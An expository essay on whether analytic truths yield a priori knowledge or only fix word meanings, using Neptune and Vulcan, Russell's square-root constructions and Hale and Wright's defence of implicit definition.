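# Do analytic truths give special access to knowledge, or do they only fix what words mean?

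## What does it mean to call a sentence analytic, and what was that meant to explain?

An analytic sentence is one that is true, or that a person can know to be true, by virtue of what its words mean. Any other true sentence is synthetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) illustrates the contrast with "Pediatricians are doctors" and "Pediatricians are rich". Whether pediatricians are rich depends on what they earn, so a listener would understand someone who said that many of them are poor, even if the claim were false. But if someone said that many pediatricians are not doctors, the listener would wonder what the speaker meant by "pediatrician".

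Philosophers cared about this modest contrast because they hoped it would explain how anyone can know mathematics, logic or a philosophical principle without making observations. If such truths are analytic, they reasoned, then anyone who understands them already has all it takes to know them. But although people decide what their words mean, and so fix what a sentence expresses, it is much less clear how that decision could assure anyone that what the sentence expresses is true.

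### Knowing without looking

Most knowledge comes from observation, or from the word of someone who has observed. A person finds out how many birds are on the beach by counting them. But mathematicians don't defend "twice two is four" by reporting that two pairs have made four in every case so far. Philosophers call such knowledge "a priori", meaning that its justification does not rest on sensory experience.

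A priori knowledge can still depend on experience. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher from whom the modern debate descends, grants at the start of his introduction to *The Critique of Pure Reason* that all knowledge begins with experience, but denies that all of it arises out of experience. Weatherson (2016), in *Analytic-Synthetic and A Priori-A Posteriori*, uses the sentence "All tigers are tigers" to explain how these claims are usually reconciled. A person with no experiences could not think about tigers, so experience enables the belief, but it does nothing to justify it. The line between enabling a belief and justifying it is not always so easy to draw. Weatherson adapts a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which a basketball player works out in imagination how to answer a defender's move. Her years of play have done more than enable the thought, though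 no particular game is her evidence for it.

Rationalists from Plato to Descartes thought the justification came from intuition, the mind's power to grasp certain truths directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many scientifically minded philosophers thought this no better than an appeal to revelation, and meaning seemed a more sober source of justification.

### Containment and synonymy

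Kant called a judgement analytic when the concept of its subject already contains the concept of its predicate. Anyone who thinks of a body thinks of something extended in space, so "All bodies are extended" is analytic. "All bodies are heavy" is synthetic because the concept of a body does not include weight, so the thinker has to join one concept to another. Kant considered 7 + 5 = 12 synthetic too, because the concepts of seven, five and addition do not contain the concept of twelve. He thought analytic judgements only spell out what a thinker already had in mind, so they could hardly account for mathematics. He held that mathematics is both synthetic and a priori, and he traced it to the mind's own activity in putting concepts together.

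However, Kant treated two tests for analyticity as one. The first was containment, and the second was that nobody can deny an analytic judgement without contradicting himself. Jerrold Katz, a philosopher of language, stressed how far these tests diverge. "Bachelors are unmarried or the moon is blue" follows from "Bachelors are unmarried", so anyone who accepts the shorter sentence and denies the longer one contradicts himself, but the concept of a bachelor contains nothing about the moon.

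Gottlob Frege, the German logician who founded modern logic in the late nineteenth century, defined analyticity without relying on what goes on in a thinker's mind. On his account, a sentence is analytic if it is a logical truth or becomes one when synonyms replace synonyms. Later philosophers came to define logical truths as sentences that stay true whatever words replace the non-logical ones. For example, "All doctors that specialize on children are doctors" is a logical truth. Replacing "doctors" with "cats", "specialize on" with "chase" and "children" with "mice" gives "All cats that chase mice are cats", which is also true. "All pediatricians are doctors" is not a logical truth, because the same sort of replacement can produce the false sentence "All mice are cats". But it is analytic, because replacing "pediatricians" with the synonym "doctors that specialize on children" turns it into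 the first sentence.

Boghossian (1996), in *Analyticity Reconsidered*, calls a sentence Frege-analytic if swapping synonyms can turn it into a logical truth, and he is careful about how much this label explains. A person who knows that two expressions are synonymous, and who also knows the relevant logical truth, can work out that the sentence is true without observation. This does not explain how she knows the synonymy or the logic, and Frege took both kinds of knowledge for granted. Some truths that seem a priori are also not Frege-analytic. We can know that whatever is red all over is not blue without inspecting objects, but "red" has no evident synonym that would turn this into a truth of logic.

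### The positivists' hope

The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna and Berlin after the First World War, wanted more from analyticity than Frege had. They were empiricists, so they held that all knowledge of fact comes from experience. Mathematics and logic posed a problem for this view, because their truths seem certain and no generalisation from experience is certain. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), which brought the movement's views to English readers, Ayer saw two options for an empiricist. He could deny that these truths are necessary, as Ayer took John Stuart Mill to have done in treating arithmetic as a generalisation from many cases. Or he could say that they have no factual content, and then explain how they can still be true and useful.

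Ayer argued against Mill by imagining a man who counts what he took to be five pairs of objects and gets nine. The man will suppose that he miscounted, that somebody removed an object, or that there never were five pairs, rather than that twice five is sometimes not ten. Ayer concluded that people let no observation count against arithmetic, and that they cannot do otherwise without breaking the rules of their own language. He therefore called a proposition analytic when its validity depends solely on the definitions of its symbols. We have to observe ants to find out whether some keep slaves, but we can know that "either some ants are parasitic or none are" without observing any, and for the same reason that sentence gives no information about ants. Ayer wrote that such truths "simply record our determination to use words in a certain fashion".

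This explains knowledge only with a further step, which the University of Notre Dame's lecture notes *Ayer on the a priori and linguistic conventions* (2011) supply on Ayer's behalf. On this account, to understand "or" is to have decided that certain sentences containing it shall be true. A speaker has no difficulty knowing what she has decided, so she should have no difficulty knowing the truth of the sentences that her decision guarantees. The account needs neither a special faculty nor any observation of the subject matter, which is what an empiricist wanted. But it depends entirely on the claim that her decision guarantees the truth of those sentences.

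### What a convention can make true

A sentence is a string of words in some language, and a proposition is what the sentence expresses. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, as "Der Schnee ist weiss" and "Snow is white" do. Semantic facts, such as the fact that "Schnee" refers to snow, link words to what they express. These facts are conventional. German speakers could have used "Schnee" for coal, and then the German sentence would have been false, but snow would still have been white.

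Katz and the linguist Paul Postal held that a theory of language should explain why, if "John killed Bill" is true, "Bill is dead" must be true. David Israel replied that the grammar of English accounts only for which propositions those sentences express, and that the entailment between those propositions is not a fact about English.

Philosophers had used the word "analytic" for two ideas at once, one about what makes a sentence true and the other about what entitles someone to believe it. Boghossian separated them, and some twenty years later gave each a one-line definition in *Postscript*. A sentence is analytic in the metaphysical sense if it is true by virtue of its meaning alone, without any contribution from the world. It is analytic in the epistemic sense if a person can justifiably believe it merely by understanding it, without any contribution from sensory experience.

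The standard objection to the metaphysical sense starts from something close to a truism:

A sentence S is true exactly when it expresses some proposition p and p is itself true.

Convention can settle which proposition S expresses, but S's expressing p does not make p true. The philosopher Gilbert Harman observed that even "Copper is copper" seems to be true partly because of a very general feature of the world, that everything is identical with itself.

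A defender can accept the truism and answer that in a few special cases, speakers do make it the case that p by meaning p. Boghossian replies that before anyone gave a meaning to the sentence "Either snow is white or it isn't", it was surely already the case that either snow was white or it wasn't, and it would have been even if nobody had ever put it into words. This is a strong reply, but the metaphysical sense still has able defenders. Boghossian lists Gillian Russell, Jared Warren, Bob Hale and Crispin Wright among them.

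The positivists wanted the metaphysical sense of "analytic" because they hoped to explain necessity as well as knowledge. They therefore needed conventions that could generate necessary truths, and they assumed that these were the same as the a priori truths. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave reasons to think they are not. In Weatherson's example, nothing could be water without containing oxygen, but it took chemistry to discover this.

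These objections do not rule out the epistemic sense of analyticity. Understanding a sentence could be enough to justify believing it even if the world is what makes it true, and Boghossian went on to defend an account of logical knowledge along these lines.

### Describing and declaring

People call sentences analytic both when they report what a word already means and when they stipulate a meaning for a new one. A lexicographer who calls "Pediatricians are doctors" analytic is reporting how English speakers use a word, and evidence about their usage could show that she is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of someone stipulating that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. This definition can't be wrong about earlier usage because there is none, and the judgement that raimexes are rational is then necessary, certain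 and a priori. These same features make arithmetic puzzling, so it is tempting to suppose that arithmetic also acquired them by stipulation.

The most famous attack on analyticity, Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), mainly concerns sentences whose truth is supposed to depend on synonymy. Quine did not challenge the logical truths. He asked what it means for two expressions to be synonymous, and found that each explanation he examined relied on another notion, such as necessity or analyticity itself, that needed explaining just as much. He concluded that nobody had drawn a boundary between analytic and synthetic sentences. Boghossian answers that anyone who denies that there are facts about synonymy must also deny that words have determinate meanings, which few philosophers are willing to do.

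Quine accepted that a definition creates synonymy when someone introduces notation purely as an abbreviation. Even if he was wrong about everything else, and every word has a clear meaning and many words are synonyms, it would still be an open question whether a speaker who declares a sentence true comes to know anything by doing so.

The answer looks easy for "raimex" because its definition is explicit, giving a familiar phrase that can replace the new word wherever it appears. More ambitious declarations give no such phrase. *On the synthetic content of implicit definitions* traces this kind of definition to the mathematician David Hilbert, who treated the axioms of Euclidean geometry as jointly defining "point", "line" and "plane". The axioms state, for example, that any two points lie on exactly one line. The words get their meaning from the pattern of relations that the axioms describe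 together, without a prior explanation of what a point is.

This procedure is called implicit definition, and Hale and Wright (2000) set out its simplest form in *Implicit Definition and the A Priori*. A speaker starts with a sentence in which every word but one already has a meaning. If f is the new word and S( ) is the rest of the sentence, with a gap where f goes, the whole sentence is S(f). The speaker stipulates that S(f) is true. On the traditional view, f then means whatever it has to mean for S(f) to express a truth.

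Stipulating that a sentence containing a new word is true is meant to give the word a meaning and make the sentence express a true proposition. The speaker is also meant to understand that proposition and know it to be true without gathering further evidence. Hale and Wright believe that some knowledge of logic and mathematics does begin this way, but they grant that it can seem puzzling, at first sight, how a decision about a word could have all these effects.

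## What changes when a speaker declares a sentence analytic?

When a speaker introduces a new word f by declaring a sentence S(f) analytic, she does change something. The word had no meaning before, and it may have one now. But there is a simple argument that this change gives her no new reason to think S(f) expresses a truth:

1. To declare S(f) analytic is to resolve that f shall mean whatever makes S(f) true.
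2. The resolution acts on the semantic facts, and leaves the subject matter of S(f) as it was.
3. The resolution does not settle whether any suitable meaning exists.
4. If a suitable meaning exists, S(f) is true. If none does, S(f) expresses nothing.
5. So the speaker has no more reason than before to think that S(f) expresses a truth.

The first step is close to a formula that Hale and Wright quote from the philosopher Paul Horwich, who states it on behalf of a view he opposes. Horwich raises four problems for that view, one of which is what ensures that there is any meaning of the required kind. The second step draws on work by Nathan Salmon, a philosopher of language.

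### What the resolution acts on

Salmon (1993), in *Analyticity and Apriority*, starts from the positivists' idea that the axioms of arithmetic are conventions. Conventions appealed to them because people can adopt one because it is useful, without evidence that it is true. Salmon agrees that a convention needs no evidence, but he thinks this is because it is "a decision, a commitment, a resolve", and a resolve is not knowledge. A person who promises to be home by six also needs no evidence for the promise, and making it doesn't mean she knows when she will be home.

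Conventions create facts about language. Salmon's example is the metal bar that once served as the standard for the meter. When people resolved to use "one meter" for the length of that bar, they made those words stand for that length, and so made the sentence "The bar is one meter long" true. But the bar already had that length, just as snow would be white whatever anyone called it. Salmon adds that people generally learn from experience what words stand for, so the facts a convention creates do little to explain how anyone knows mathematics a priori.

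### Neptune and Vulcan

In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice named an unknown planet to account for an irregularity in the orbit of a known one. By the 1840s Uranus was drifting away from its calculated positions. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier recalculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn and found that it did not explain the drift. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, follows the search through the records of the French Academy of Sciences. Le Verrier considered and rejected a resisting ether, a large moon and a comet, and he would alter the law of gravitation only as a last resort, which left an undiscovered planet as the explanation. He presented its orbit and mass to the Academy on 31 August 1846, and on 18 September he asked Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory by letter to look for it. Galle found it on the night of 23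 September, the day the letter arrived, less than one degree from the predicted position.

*The Naming of Neptune* (Kollerstrom 2009) establishes from letters and newspapers that the planet was named a few days after it was sighted, though philosophers often tell the story as if Le Verrier had named it from his calculations alone. Le Verrier received Galle's report on 28 September, and two French papers published his proposal of "Neptune" on the 30th. Galle had suggested "Janus", two Cambridge astronomers wanted "Oceanus", and François Arago, the director of the Paris Observatory, vowed to call it only Le Verrier's planet. The quarrel continued into 1847. It was entirely about what a word should stand for, and no outcome could have changed the planet or its pull on Uranus.

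In 1859 Le Verrier found a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounted for 526.7 arcseconds of this movement per century, but Le Verrier had to add another 38 to fit the times at which observers had seen Mercury cross the Sun's face. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so the unexplained part was about a hundredth of a degree per century. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that the astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the unexplained part to 42.95 arcseconds in 1882. Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, or a ring of debris, lay inside Mercury's orbit. Sheehan and Misch observe that this explanation rested on the same assumption that had succeeded with Neptune.

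This time, too, somebody reported seeing the planet: Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor with a home-made observatory, wrote to Le Verrier that he had watched a small dark spot cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced on 31 December, questioned him for an hour and came away convinced. By February 1860 the new planet was called "Vulcan", though PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* notes that nobody recorded who chose the name. France gave Lescarbault the Légion d'honneur.

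There were early reasons to doubt that Vulcan existed. Lescarbault's spot looked too small to account for all of Mercury's excess precession, and when one astronomer predicted that Vulcan would cross the Sun again between 29 March and 7 April 1860, observers in Australia and India watched for it and saw nothing. Later searches also failed. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity yielded the extra 43 arcseconds per century without an additional planet. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), a review of the evidence for another undiscovered planet, contrasts the trouble with Uranus, which led to the discovery of a planet, with the trouble with Mercury, which it links to "fundamentally new physics".

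The two acts of naming were very similar. In each case Le Verrier's calculations pointed to a planet, an observer reported seeing it, and astronomers named it after a Roman god. An astronomer in 1860 could not have discovered that "Vulcan" named nothing just by reflecting on what he had decided to mean by the word, because finding that out required someone to observe the Sun.

Whether a name succeeds also depends on how much the speaker builds into the declaration. Le Verrier had placed his planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the real figure is closer to 30, and had given it about twice its real mass. In 1848 the physicist Jacques Babinet told the Academy that nobody still believed the planet Galle had seen was the one Le Verrier had calculated, and he proposed a further planet, "Hyperion", to account for the discrepancy. Le Verrier replied that he had put Neptune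 a little too far out but had also made it a little too big, so the two errors offset each other. Laskar thinks he was right. But if astronomers had decided that "Neptune" would name a planet with exactly the orbit Le Verrier published, the name would have failed, even though Galle had seen the planet.

### Sixty per cent

Suppose an astronomer in early 1860 is 60% confident that a planet inside Mercury's orbit causes the excess precession of Mercury's perihelion. If she states this hypothesis in ordinary words, she gives the sentence a 60% chance of being true and a 40% chance of being false. She then declares "Vulcan causes the excess" analytic, stipulating that "Vulcan" can only name a planet inside Mercury's orbit. A suitable meaning for "Vulcan" exists if such a planet causes the excess, and not otherwise.

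| | True | False | Expresses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A planet inside Mercury's orbit causes the excess" | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| "Vulcan causes the excess", declared analytic | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Her declaration removes any risk that the sentence is false, but it moves the whole 40% into the last column, where the sentence expresses nothing, and leaves the chance of truth unchanged. She gains only the conditional that if her sentence expresses anything, it expresses a truth. The probability that the second sentence is true, given that it expresses something, is 0.6/0.6, or 1. For the first sentence it is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 0.6. She can be certain of the conditional without using a telescope. To know that the sentence itself is true, she must also know that it expresses something, and she is only 60% confident of that.

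Suppose a bookmaker sells the speaker a ticket that pays one dollar if her sentence is true. The ticket is worth 60 cents to her, whether or not she declares the sentence analytic. If the bookmaker also agrees to refund the price of the ticket if the sentence turns out to express nothing, the speaker can no longer lose, so the fair price rises to one dollar. But at that price she just gets her dollar back whether or not there is a planet, so her guarantee against losing gives her no information about Mercury.

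She could raise her 60% by broadening what "Vulcan" can name. Le Verrier thought that a group of small bodies, rather than a planet, might be responsible. If she gives that possibility 15% and lets "Vulcan" name either the planet or the group, her sentence has a 75% chance of being true, but she would already have given 75% to the claim that one or the other causes the excess. She could even let "Vulcan" name whatever causes the excess. The name would then refer to something, because relativity traces the excess to the curvature of spacetime around the Sun. Her sentence would be true, but she still wouldn't know whether there was a planet or group of bodies near Mercury.

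### Theft and honest toil

Critics have long complained that postulation is an attempt to get something for nothing. The best-known version is a remark by Bertrand Russell in his *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919), in a discussion of the square root of 2. No ratio of whole numbers has 2 as its square. We can divide the positive ratios into those whose squares are less than 2 and those whose squares are greater. The lower class has no largest member, since ratios such as 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414 keep increasing without end, and the upper class has no smallest, so there is a gap between them where √2 ought to be.

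People had filled this gap by postulating a number, and the mathematician Richard Dedekind set up an axiom that every such gap is filled. Russell wrote that the advantages of postulating what we want are "the same as the advantages of theft over honest toil". A person who postulates √2 in this way in effect decides that "√2" will mean whatever fills the gap, but nothing fills it if ratios are the only numbers she has.

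Russell's "honest toil" meant finding something first and naming it afterwards. He defined √2 as the class of all ratios whose squares are less than 2, and the other real numbers as similar classes of ratios. Anyone who already accepts ratios and classes of them has everything this definition requires. Russell could then prove that the series of these classes has no gaps, which Dedekind had assumed as an axiom.

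He dealt with the square root of −1 in a similar way. He took a complex number to be an ordered pair of real numbers, with this rule for multiplication:

(x, y) × (x′, y′) = (xx′ − yy′, xy′ + x′y)

By this rule, (0, 1) multiplied by itself is (−1, 0), which represents −1, so (0, 1) can serve as the square root of −1.

Russell admits that mathematicians had used complex numbers profitably for a long time before anyone defined them precisely. Like the astronomers who named Neptune, they assumed that something suitable existed, and it did. Russell objects that their success did not show they had been entitled to assume this. His own method also makes an assumption, that classes exist. But he was already relying on classes in his account of the whole numbers, so √2 and √−1 required no further assumptions.

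### Why "lupina" is safe

Some declarations carry no such risk. Hale and Wright imagine deciding that "lupina" shall mean the same as "female wolf". That decision is enough to make "A female wolf is a lupina" true. The speaker need not wonder whether a suitable meaning exists, because "female wolf" already has one and she understands it. In terms of the astronomer's example, she is 100% confident before she starts.

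She also doesn't need any wolves to exist. If wolves died out, "female wolf" would keep its meaning, and it would still be true that anything that is a female wolf is a lupina. "Vulcan", by contrast, names a single object, and the name fails if that object doesn't exist. The speaker would run the same kind of risk if she also declared that there is a lupina in her garden, because her decision about a word doesn't determine whether a wolf is there.

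However, the abbreviation is safe only because it relies on things she already knows. Like other Frege-analytic sentences, "A female wolf is a lupina" rests on a truth of logic, here "A female wolf is a female wolf", that the synonymy does not explain. Quine's essay "Truth by Convention", discussed in detail in the lecture notes *Ayer and Quine on the a priori* (2004), describes such a definition as a licence to rewrite one sentence as another. The definition can turn an old truth into a new one, but it can't supply the original truth.

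A defender of implicit definition cannot treat every declaration as an abbreviation because, as Hale and Wright insist, the point of the method was to define a word without relying on an existing phrase that means the same thing.

### Which steps are in dispute

Horwich himself would deny that a failed declaration leaves the sentence expressing nothing. He thinks that words get their meanings from how people use them, and that accepting S(f) is part of how people use f. But people can accept a false sentence. If Horwich is right, the astronomer's 40% is again the chance that her sentence is false. The chance that it is true is still 60%, so the argument's conclusion would hold without its fourth step.

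The second step is more contentious. Anyone who holds that some sentences are true because of their meaning alone will deny that a resolution always leaves the subject matter unchanged. Salmon's claim is very hard to deny for a metal bar or a planet, but it is less obvious for "Either some ants are parasitic or none are", because philosophers disagree about what the subject matter of a logical truth is, or whether it has one.

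Hale and Wright object to the first and third steps, at least as Horwich understands them. They think he pictures the speaker as trying to pick out one meaning from a stock that already exists, much as an astronomer picks out a planet, so she depends on the stock containing what she needs. They see no reason to believe in such a stock. In their view, a suitable meaning exists because the speaker intends the word to have one, provided that her stipulation is free of certain faults, the most glaring being self-contradiction.

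Even on this reply, the speaker's resolve is not enough, since resolving that a stipulation is free of faults doesn't make it so. Hale and Wright accept that whether a word introduced this way can play a part in successful communication is a real question. But it is a very different question from whether a planet exists. A speaker could look for a contradiction without observing anything, and if she could rule out the other faults the same way, she might have a priori grounds for thinking her sentence expresses a truth.

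They do not claim this for names like "Vulcan". They say a name refers to something only if the world contains a suitable object, and no decision can substitute for that. So they agree with Horwich about the two planets but disagree with him about whether the basic words of logic and mathematics depend on the world in the same way.

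## Can the declaration fail, and what does the sentence say then?

Gilbert Harman described a view on which a declaration about one's own words cannot fail. A person who intends to raise her hand may be wrong to believe that it is going up. But on this view, if she intends to use her words so that a sentence is true, then it is true as she uses it. The lecture notes *Boghossian & Harman on the analytic theory of the a priori* (2011) reply that this kind of intention can fail too. Their example is "tonk", an invented connective whose rules would let anyone infer any sentence from any other. Nobody can make those inferences valid by intending them to be. The notes leave open whether "tonk" has a meaning that does not make its rules valid or has no meaning at all.

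### Horwich's four problems

In *Implicit Definition, Analytic Truth, and Apriori Knowledge* (1997), Horwich objects to the view that a word f takes on whatever meaning it needs for the sentence S(f) to be true. He asks what ensures that there is such a meaning. The other words in S(f) already have meanings, which may make the sentence false whatever f means. For example, "Snow is green and the Moon is f" is false on any meaning of f, because snow is not green. Hale and Wright find this case uninteresting. They take more seriously the stipulations that look innocent but turn out to contradict themselves, as Frege's axiom about classes did.

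There may also be too many suitable meanings. "Some plane figures are f" is true whether f means "square", "round" or "triangular". So Horwich asks what ensures that only one meaning fits.

Even if exactly one meaning fits, he doubts that a speaker can give it to a word just by declaring that the word has it. Nobody can turn a wall red by saying "Let it be red", because somebody has to paint it, and he thinks a word also needs more than a declaration. Finally, if the word does acquire the right meaning, he wants to know what explains this. His own theory is, roughly, that a word gets its meaning from how people use it.

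### Jack the Ripper

Hale and Wright think these problems come from treating definition as a kind of naming. They imagine a Victorian policeman who says of a series of murders in London, "Let's call the perpetrator of these ghastly crimes 'Jack the Ripper'". His proposal works only if there was a single perpetrator. If the murders were committed by a gang or by several men copying one another, or if the victims all died in bizarre accidents, the name refers to nobody. Horwich, as Hale and Wright read him, puts the speaker who stipulates S(f) in the same position, except that f has to pick out a meaning rather than a murderer.

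Hale and Wright reject this picture for the basic words of logic and mathematics. They think we can invent a meaning through a definition that gives a word a new pattern of use, which people can follow without translating the word into ones they already have. They compare this to making a mould and stipulating that a new shape-word applies to whatever fits it. Someone who watched this could not sensibly doubt that there was such a shape.

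They also use the policeman to dismiss the problems about possession and explanation. If one man did commit all the murders, and the policeman has proposed to call that man "Jack the Ripper", nothing further has to happen for the name to be his. (They think the naming picture has a different problem, about whether the speaker would understand the word she had defined.)

This reply seems right, within limits. A word's meaning, unlike a wall's colour, is set by convention. *On Stipulation* gives the example of an author who announces that in her book "poverty" will mean having an income too low to meet one's basic needs. She is giving the word a meaning rather than describing how anyone already uses it. She can do this by announcing it, but only within her book and only if readers go along with her. Hale and Wright set aside the possibility that nobody takes up the policeman's name. That possibility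 matters much more for a word that other people already use in another sense.

### A meaning or a set of conditions?

For Hale and Wright, what matters is whether the stipulation gives f a use that people can communicate with. To do this, the stipulation must at least be consistent. To support a priori knowledge, it must also be conservative, which means roughly that it adds no new claims about matters people could already discuss without f.

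A stipulation can meet both conditions and still not explain how to use a word in other sentences. Hale and Wright's example is "If the Moon exists, then it is f". This contradicts nothing and doesn't commit the speaker to the Moon's existence, but it gives her no idea what it would take for Saturn or a cricket ball to be f. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that anyone who grasps the thought that one thing is F must also be able to grasp the thought that another thing is F. Hale and Wright adapt this into a requirement on definitions, which they call generality.

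Hale and Wright add a requirement that the rules for a word should fit one another, which they call harmony. Suppose a speaker adds a symbol "%" to arithmetic. To assert "%x, x is A", she must show that an arbitrary number is A, just as she would for "Every number is A". But she may infer from it only that a particular even number is A. Her rules never lead to a contradiction, and they let her prove nothing new in the old vocabulary. Hale and Wright still find it natural to say that "%" has no meaning, because nobody could understand why she must prove something about all the numbers in order to draw conclusions about only the even ones.

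So Hale and Wright have restated the existence problem rather than removed it. The speaker no longer depends on a stock of ready-made meanings, but her stipulation does have to meet these conditions. *On the synthetic content of implicit definitions* makes a similar objection about the axioms of geometry. "Point", "line" and "plane" can have suitable meanings only if some interpretation makes all the axioms true together, and whoever lays down the axioms doesn't decide whether one does. The mould illustrates the same limit. Hale and Wright grant that in one sense the shape existed all along, as a way that matter could be arranged. A craftsman can create the concept of a shape by making a mould for it, but only if matter can be arranged in that shape, which rules out a round cube.

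The restatement still matters, because a speaker can look for a contradiction without making any observations. She may miss one, as Frege did. Even if she could confirm that her stipulation meets every condition on the list, the list may be incomplete. Hale and Wright do not claim to have proved it complete, and they acknowledge in *Focus Restored* (2009) that there is still a great deal to say about how their account works in detail.

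Some philosophers doubt that definitions ever create meanings. In *Implicit Definitions, Part 4*, Wolfgang Schwarz concludes that whenever an implicit definition seems to introduce a new expression, either an explicit definition is readily available or nobody is defining anything. If our everyday beliefs about pain define "pain", the explicit definition would be roughly "Pain is the state that behaves as these beliefs describe". If Schwarz is right, the speaker, like the policeman, depends on whether something fits a description.

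Hale and Wright's account implies that a declaration can do all that a definition needs to do for a word even if the declared sentence is not true. "The Moon is f" cannot be true unless the Moon exists, so it is not conservative, and they would not let a speaker stipulate it. But they say it gives f a meaning just as well as "If the Moon exists, then it is f" does. Similarly, "Jack the Ripper is the perpetrator of this series of killings" explains the name just as well as "If anyone singly perpetrated all these killings, it was Jack the Ripper", although only the conditional is safe to stipulate.

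### Outcomes other than truth and silence

The original argument allowed a declared sentence only two fates, to express a truth or to express nothing. There are at least four others.

A sentence declared analytic can still be false, because its words keep their public meaning. Suppose a speaker declares "All pediatricians are rich" analytic. If she has told her listeners what she is doing, they may take her to mean "rich doctor who specializes in children" by "pediatrician". What she says is then true, but it is no longer about poor pediatricians. If everyone else goes on using the word as before, however, the English sentence she uttered remains false as long as one pediatrician is poor.

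In *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, Deutsch (2020) relies on this distinction between what a speaker means by a word and what the word means in the language. He argues that philosophers who hope to improve our concepts by changing what words mean don't know how to change a word's meaning in the shared language. They can easily stipulate a meaning, he says, but will gain very little by doing so. Horwich's comparison with the wall therefore has some force for words already in use, because one person's declaration does not change what millions of other people mean by "pediatrician".

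If, as Horwich holds, people give a new word its meaning just by accepting a sentence that contains it, that sentence can also be meaningful but false. In his theory, the use of each word stems from a basic pattern in what people accept. *Horwich on Meaning and Use* quotes his account of "red", where the pattern is roughly a disposition to apply the word to a surface one is looking at when, and only when, the surface is clearly red. Scientific words, in his theory, get their meanings from people's acceptance of theories. Horwich (1998) concludes that a word introduced through certain sentences gets its meaning from our regarding them as true, "even if they are not true".

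Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, and they planned experiments to study it. There is no such substance. If "phlogiston" could only have had a meaning that made the theory true, later chemists could have called the theory meaningless but not false. Horwich can say that they understood the theory and found it false. Hale and Wright count it as an advantage of his view that scientific hypotheses can help fix the meanings of their own terms and still be refutable.

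Boghossian once resisted this kind of outcome, but Michael Dummett's example of "boche", a term of abuse for Germans, changed his mind. Its users apply it to anyone who is German and infer from it that the person is cruel. No meaning could make both steps reliable unless all Germans were cruel. Boghossian had thought that such a word expresses no concept. In *Epistemic Analyticity* (2003), however, he finds it hard to believe that racists who use such words fail to express complete thoughts, and he now calls the concept defective rather than missing. He also separates two claims that a defender of implicit definition might easily confuse: that people must hold a sentence true to mean a certain thing by it, and that the sentence is true.

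If several meanings fit a declaration equally well, the result is indeterminate. Wright (2005), in *Vagueness, Response-Dependence and Rule-Following*, discusses Timothy Williamson's invented word "dommal". Its only rules are that it applies to every dog and that it applies only to mammals. So a spaniel is a dommal and a lizard is not, but nothing settles whether a cat is one. "Dommal" could mean "dog", "mammal" or "dog or cat".

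"Every dog is a dommal" is true on all of these meanings, but it is much less clear what a speaker would know by knowing that it is true. If "dommal" means "dog", the sentence means only that every dog is a dog, which is a truth of logic, and if it means "mammal", the sentence states a fact of zoology. Hale and Wright reply to worries of this kind that no definition has to settle every question. How precise a definition should be depends on what people want to do with it, and a speaker who discusses only dogs and lizards will never notice the gap in "dommal". They add that every method of teaching a meaning leaves some questions open, so critics would need to show that implicit definition is especially bad in this respect.

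Mathematicians sometimes don't want a term to have a unique meaning. A group is a set of objects with an operation for combining them, written *, and an element e that leaves every object unchanged when combined with it, along with some further conditions. For example, e is 0 when the operation is adding whole numbers, and 1 when it is multiplying positive fractions. Schwarz points out that if any group exists, then any object can play the part of e in some group. If no group exists, nothing can. Either way, the group axioms cannot pick out one thing for "e" to name. He thinks they do define what it takes for a set, an element and an operation to form a group.

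Finally, a stipulation can give a word a use that is coherent only up to a point. We could stipulate that a word is "heterological" if it does not describe itself. "Long" is heterological because it is a short word, but "short" describes itself, so it is not. People can sort words this way without trouble until they reach "heterological" itself. If it doesn't describe itself, then it is heterological, so it does describe itself. If it does describe itself, then it is heterological, so it doesn't. Hale and Wright describe a definition that works well in this way until someone applies the new word to itself. They think it would be too hasty to say that every inconsistent stipulation completely fails to fix a meaning, and they are tempted to see Frege's axiom as a partial explanation of what a set is. But a contradictory sentence is not true, so nobody can know it to be true, even if the word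 is useful in ordinary cases.

### Names without bearers

Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence containing a name that refers to nothing, such as "Vulcan causes the excess", is false or expresses nothing. The answer depends on what they think a name contributes to a sentence. One common view is that it contributes only the thing it names. *Negative existentials* reports that many philosophers of language conclude that when there is no such thing, a simple sentence containing the name does not express a complete proposition. David Braun defends a more moderate version, in which the sentence expresses a proposition with a gap where the object should be.

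Bertrand Russell treated ordinary names as abbreviated descriptions. If "Vulcan" is short for "the planet inside Mercury's orbit that causes the excess", then "Vulcan causes the excess" means in part that there is such a planet. Since there isn't one, the sentence expresses a complete but false proposition.

Other philosophers reach the same verdict without turning names into descriptions. They use a "free" logic, which allows names to lack bearers. *What to Say When There Is Nothing to Talk About* (Dumitru and Kroon, 2008) gives the example of Mark Sainsbury's theory, which counts every simple sentence containing an empty name as false. Since "Vulcan exists" is then false, "Vulcan does not exist" is true. Its truth is much harder to explain if sentences with empty names express nothing, because astronomers clearly discovered something they could report in those words.

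The philosopher Andrew Bacon thinks that making all the simple sentences false goes too far. According to *Empty Names and Two-Valued Positive Free Logic*, he would count such a sentence as true if it attributes a property that a thing can have without existing, and if the thing that the name would have named has that property. Being something Le Verrier believed in might be such a property. But nothing can pull on Mercury without existing, so Bacon and Sainsbury would agree that "Vulcan causes the excess" is false.

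The case for "false" seems stronger. Those who doubted Le Verrier's explanation understood what he was claiming and denied it. David Lewis assumed that a theory's postulate is false if its new term refers to nothing, though he allowed that this might not hold for every sentence containing such a term.

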